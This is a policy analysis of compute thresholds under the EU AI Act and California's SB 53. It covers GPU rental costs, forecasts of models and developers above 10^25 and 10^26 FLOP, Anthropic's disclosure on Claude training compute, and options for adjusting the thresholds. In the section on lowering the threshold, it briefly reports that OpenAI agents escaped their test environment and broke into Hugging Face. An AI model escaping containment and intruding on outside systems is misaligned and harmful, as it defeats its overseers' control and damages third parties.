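In October 2025 an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price the run would cost about $12 million. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, which would bring the cost to $16 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a different index, based on transactions with specialised cloud companies, stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. At that price the run would cost $19 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP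 would cost $190 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, the cost of a training run of a given size falls by a factor of 1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 in five years. The European threshold would then cost about $5 million to reach and the Californian one about $52 million. Many more companies could afford such runs, as could some universities and governments.

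Recent H100 rental prices, by contrast, rose by almost 40 per cent in five months because demand grew so fast, according to SemiAnalysis, which found that most people in the industry had expected them to fall as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Rents can rise while price-performance improves, because price-performance measures what the best new chip offers for its purchase price, while rents also depend on how many chips are free. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause of the rise in 2026 was Anthropic and OpenAI buying up capacity. The leading developers' growth can therefore make it more expensive for others to join them, at least for a while.

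A newcomer might also struggle to find the chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to arrive before August or September. A company that needs 2,900 chips for three months would probably have to plan well ahead or sign a longer contract than it wants.

A training run at either legal threshold is a small expense for the leading companies. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reaches nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At October's H100 price, that would pay for about 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP. How many models such a company trains above the threshold depends on how it chooses to use its compute, which makes it even harder to predict the number of models from the number of developers.

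### Firms entering and leaving

The world has enough AI chips for many more developers to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Although the leading developers are growing quickly, Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems or serves existing models, but 2,900 chips is a tiny part of a total stock equivalent to about 16 million H100s.

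Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. This would leave less compute for other developers, but it need not raise the largest model share, because the two companies could spread their training over many models.

Several firms have already dropped out or been bought. Inflection, which has two models on the mid-2025 list, largely stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. A cumulative count of developers would still include it. Three companies on Forbes's 2025 list of 50 AI start-ups were no longer independent a year later, according to MarketScale, a business media company. One was xAI, which SpaceX bought. The purchase didn't reduce the number of developers, since xAI still planned to expand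 its own data centre, though xAI also rented an older one to Anthropic, a competitor.

Newcomers have raised large sums but released little. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, both released their first models in 2026. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on an index of model performance, on which a model needed 54 to place fifth. It puts Thinking Machines' best models at 25 and 26. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had released nothing by October.

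### Forecasts of developer numbers

Published forecasts mostly concern developers at the frontier, a much smaller group than those above a fixed threshold. In May 2023, dschwarz, PeteWildeford and will_aldred (2023) posted the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In November 2025, after 67 people had made forecasts, the estimate was 6. The page for a related question, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), lists the range around that estimate as 4.6 to 8.1. The estimate from a parallel market on Manifold, where users bet with play money, was 6.5.

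It is hard to predict which developers will reach the frontier. In April 2023, the background to the Metaculus questions, as copied on Manifold, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as frontier laboratories, and Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as those that would join them with about ten times more training compute. Of the second four, only Meta was among the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. xAI, which the background did not list, had the largest run of those 12 developers.

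Metaculus also asks how many new laboratories will become leading ones within two years of their founding, before 2030. In November 2025 forecasters gave a 41 per cent chance to none or one and 45 per cent to two or three. By mid-2026 the odds displayed with Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* were 50 per cent for none or one and 33 per cent for two or three. Few people took part, but they had become more doubtful that new laboratories would join the leading ones.

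FutureSearch is even more doubtful. It forecasts when each of six new companies will first have a frontier model, defined as one that ranks in the top five of a recognised index or that independent experts judge to be at that level. The median dates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The median dates for the other three range from 2036 to 2039. For four of the six companies, the forecast interval extends to "never".

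These companies could pass the legal thresholds much sooner. FutureSearch also forecasts their computing capacity at the end of 2028, in gigawatts of electric power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio, the smallest of the six median forecasts, 0.028 gigawatts for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, equals about 25,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over eight times the European threshold. Each of the other five companies could pass 10^26 FLOP in the same time with a third of its capacity.

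The ranges are wide, and a company that can do such a run may choose to train smaller models or run many experiments instead. Still, FutureSearch's figures make it quite possible that all six will be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold years before any of them reaches the frontier.

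## Whether rising counts make fixed thresholds unworkable

Epoch AI concludes from its projection that a law with a fixed threshold will need either more regulatory capacity or a threshold that moves. The argument has three premises:

1. The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising.
2. Each extra model adds work for regulators and developers.
3. A model trained with a fixed amount of compute matters less as the frontier moves on.

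The count will almost certainly rise, but the other two premises are only partly true. In December 2026 Anthropic also disclosed figures suggesting that California's threshold covers too few capable models, which is a different problem.

### How the counts compare with the forecasts

A cumulative count can't fall, so it stops rising only if developers stop releasing models above the threshold. How fast it will rise is much less certain. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, of which two had central estimates above 10^26. The median forecasts for the number of models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 are 24 (Kumar and Manning) and about 30 (Epoch). To match those forecasts, developers would have had to release 22 to 28 more such models in eighteen months.

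It is hard to tell whether they did, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. Any count for late 2026 therefore relies largely on outside estimates, which Anthropic has now given a reason to distrust. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, posted the same figure on X that day and said that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

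backslashN (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training. California's SB 53 counts post-training too, so these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

"Most" still leaves room for larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He did lower his own estimate for the Opus 4 models, which had been about 3 × 10^26. He now guesses that they have 450 billion active parameters (those the model uses on each token) instead of 650 billion, and that Anthropic used 60 training tokens per active parameter instead of 120. The usual formula then gives

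6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about a quarter of his earlier figure.

If every compute estimate near the frontier were four times too high, models would pass each threshold about 11 months later than forecast, with compute growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch's forecast would fall from 30 models to little more than 10 by the start of 2027, and from 235 to about 145 by 2030.

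But Anthropic's statement covers only its own models, which made up 5 of the 33 on the mid-2025 list. At that share, four or five of Epoch's 30 would be Anthropic's, and about 25 would remain even if none of those passed the threshold. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, estimates for other companies should be less inflated.

The disclosure casts more doubt on the data behind the forecasts. Both forecasts use Epoch's database, which includes some compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores. A company with better training methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so these estimates overstate how much it used. Epoch could not detect this when it tested the method, because it could test only models with known compute.

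The number of models above a threshold can depend heavily on one estimate. In mid-2025, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were the only two models estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is more than 50 per cent too high, only Grok-3 was above it. The new statement doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released it in 2025.

Kaplan goes further and argues that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report. If several companies did this, the count above 10^26 would grow slowly while capabilities kept improving. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning also need it. Nesov expects the model that Anthropic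 plans to start pretraining in January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is a quarter of his earlier forecast but still 15 times the Californian threshold.

### How much work each model adds

Some duties apply to each model and others to each company. The number of EU model evaluations and California transparency reports rises with the number of models, while a large developer under SB 53 writes one risk framework for the whole company.

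SB 53 limits the burden further with its $500 million revenue test, which counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Cheaper computing power brings more companies over 10^26 FLOP but does not raise their revenue. A start-up could spend $190 million on such a run and still not need the framework. The European presumption of systemic risk has no revenue test, so falling costs can bring small companies under the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models.

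Cumulative counts also overstate regulators' workload, since companies will have withdrawn many older models. The number of new models each year is a better guide. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 a year above 10^25 FLOP through 2028, or about three a month. That seems manageable, especially if most come from companies that regulators already know.

Epoch's figures for the end of the decade are harder to dismiss. If more than 300 new models a year do exceed 10^26 FLOP, regulators will face about six a week, too many to examine closely without a very large staff.

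Covering more companies also has benefits. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that SB 53 is partly a way of collecting evidence about AI risks for later policy. Reports from more companies would provide more of that evidence. The Carnegie report treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle.

### Whether a fixed amount of compute matters less over time

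A fixed threshold shrinks relative to the largest training runs as those runs grow. In 2025, 10^25 FLOP was about 1/46 of the compute used to train Grok-3. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, 10^25 FLOP will be about 1/4,500 of the largest run in 2028.

In absolute terms it matters more, because of algorithmic progress. If better methods triple what developers get from the same compute every year, a 10^25 FLOP run in 2028 will match a 2025 run of

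10^25 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

which is more than half of what Grok-3 took. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Algorithmic progress per year | 2025 equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run in 2028 | Compared with Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 5.8 × 10^25 | about an eighth |
| 3x | 2.7 × 10^26 | over half |
| 5.3x | 1.5 × 10^27 | over three times |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range Epoch cited in May 2025. More recent evidence supports the middle or upper part of that range. Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 improved efficiency by about 3x. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in capability. If Anthropic's training runs grew 4.6-fold a year, that would mean algorithmic progress of more than 4.6x a year, but a lower rate would be enough if they grew more slowly.

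The calculation assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many help large runs more. In his hypothetical example, a new model design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Progress measured at the frontier may therefore overstate the gains at 10^25 FLOP once the largest runs are a thousand times bigger than that. Distillation from larger models has the opposite effect, adding to the gains at 10^25 FLOP.

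Whether the premise supports a higher threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger lies in new capabilities that nobody has studied or prepared for, regulators should focus on the frontier as it advances and can worry less about models well behind it. By the time a capability is cheap to develop, people will have seen what it can do in earlier models, and companies and governments will have had time to build defences.

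A model that is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, stays dangerous when better models exist. It may even become more dangerous, because many more people can train or obtain one like it. On this view, a fixed threshold gradually becomes too high. If the compute needed to match Grok-3 falls by a factor of three each year, it drops below 10^26 FLOP in about July 2026 and below 10^25 in the second half of 2028. Anthropic's disclosure fits this pattern. The pattern is a serious problem for the argument from rising counts, because a regulator could have too many models above the threshold and still miss important ones below it.

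### More regulatory capacity

The simplest response to rising counts is to keep the threshold and either hire more people or let outside auditors do much of the work. California is moving towards using outside auditors. In 2026 it passed a law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November a state review recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

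A fixed threshold continues to cover capable models after the frontier moves past them. Auditors can also charge the companies they audit, so auditing capacity can grow with the number of models.

The main objection is that auditors who depend on the companies for business have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, raised it against Anthropic's draft federal bill, which requires outside evaluators but doesn't license them. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing would help, but the state would then need its own experts to judge the auditors. Also, if most models above the threshold are ordinary products, much of the money goes to checking models that pose little risk.

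### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold would let regulators focus on the most compute-intensive models. To keep the number of new models above it roughly constant, the threshold would have to rise about as fast as the compute used in the largest training run, which grows tenfold every year and a half.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's training compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so through a delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. No change had taken effect by 27 July 2026.

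Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but they can justify opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes computing power cheaper, which brings more models over the threshold and is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower it. The Commission therefore has to decide whether the threshold should rise with the most advanced models or correspond to a level of capability.

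In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must also consider how early a company can know that the law will apply to it.

The main objection to raising the threshold is that it would exempt models from extra duties without making them any safer. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below a threshold of 10^27 FLOP by more than a factor of ten.

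### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning consider a frontier-connected threshold, which rises with the largest training run to date and covers every model within one order of magnitude of it. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within this range from 2025 to 2028. Unlike the count above a fixed threshold, this number shows no rising trend, because their curve puts about the same number of models in each order of magnitude.

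The best argument for a frontier-connected threshold is that regulators could plan their staffing and would always be dealing with the biggest models. But the number of models it covers is stable only if competition at the frontier is. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 have anywhere from 3 to 56 models in the range it would cover. If many more companies caught up, a frontier-connected threshold would also cover many more models.

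A threshold set relative to the largest training run would also be hard to apply. A company would have to know how much training compute its biggest competitor used, which is usually secret, and another company's run could suddenly change its duties. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A competitor's run of 5 × 10^27 would then raise it to 5 × 10^26, and models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be covered. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing a new threshold once a year.

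Based on Anthropic's disclosure, if the largest training run used 10^27 FLOP, a frontier-connected threshold would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The most capable models are no longer always the ones trained with the most compute, and may never have been.

### The dispute over lowering the threshold to 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large AI developers. McCandlish says Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He now argues that 10^26 misses some very capable models. He also argues that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, and he considers that reasonable.

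McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the platform. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold alone might not have made it reportable, since many of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 have to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

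Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, also classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he added that the costs would fall hardest on small developers, because larger ones can absorb them more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The same article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

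The forecasts partly support Sacks, since a run of 10^25 FLOP could cost as little as $5 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford. But "most of Silicon Valley" goes well beyond the forecasts, at least for this decade. The top of Kumar and Manning's interval is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028. Even four times that number would be about 1,200 models, from fewer companies, many of them outside California. Most start-ups use other companies' models and have no reason to train at this scale.

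The details of the law could greatly change how many companies it covers. If start-ups that fine-tune an open model had to count the original model's training compute, the law might cover thousands of companies. The EU's one-third rule for modified models avoids this. A revenue test would protect small companies more directly, and Anthropic's recommendation applies only to large developers.

McCandlish's figures also count against part of the objection. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of models at or near the frontier, however large the largest run may be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the changes Anthropic promised after the leak concerned a separate issue, the bill's wording on which state laws it would override.

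A lower threshold makes the problem of rising counts worse. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is twice as high at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^26. Algorithmic progress will also erode the lower threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress.

McCandlish therefore wants rules to consider capabilities and the speed of AI-driven research as well as the size of a run. But compute is hard to replace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for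 o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.
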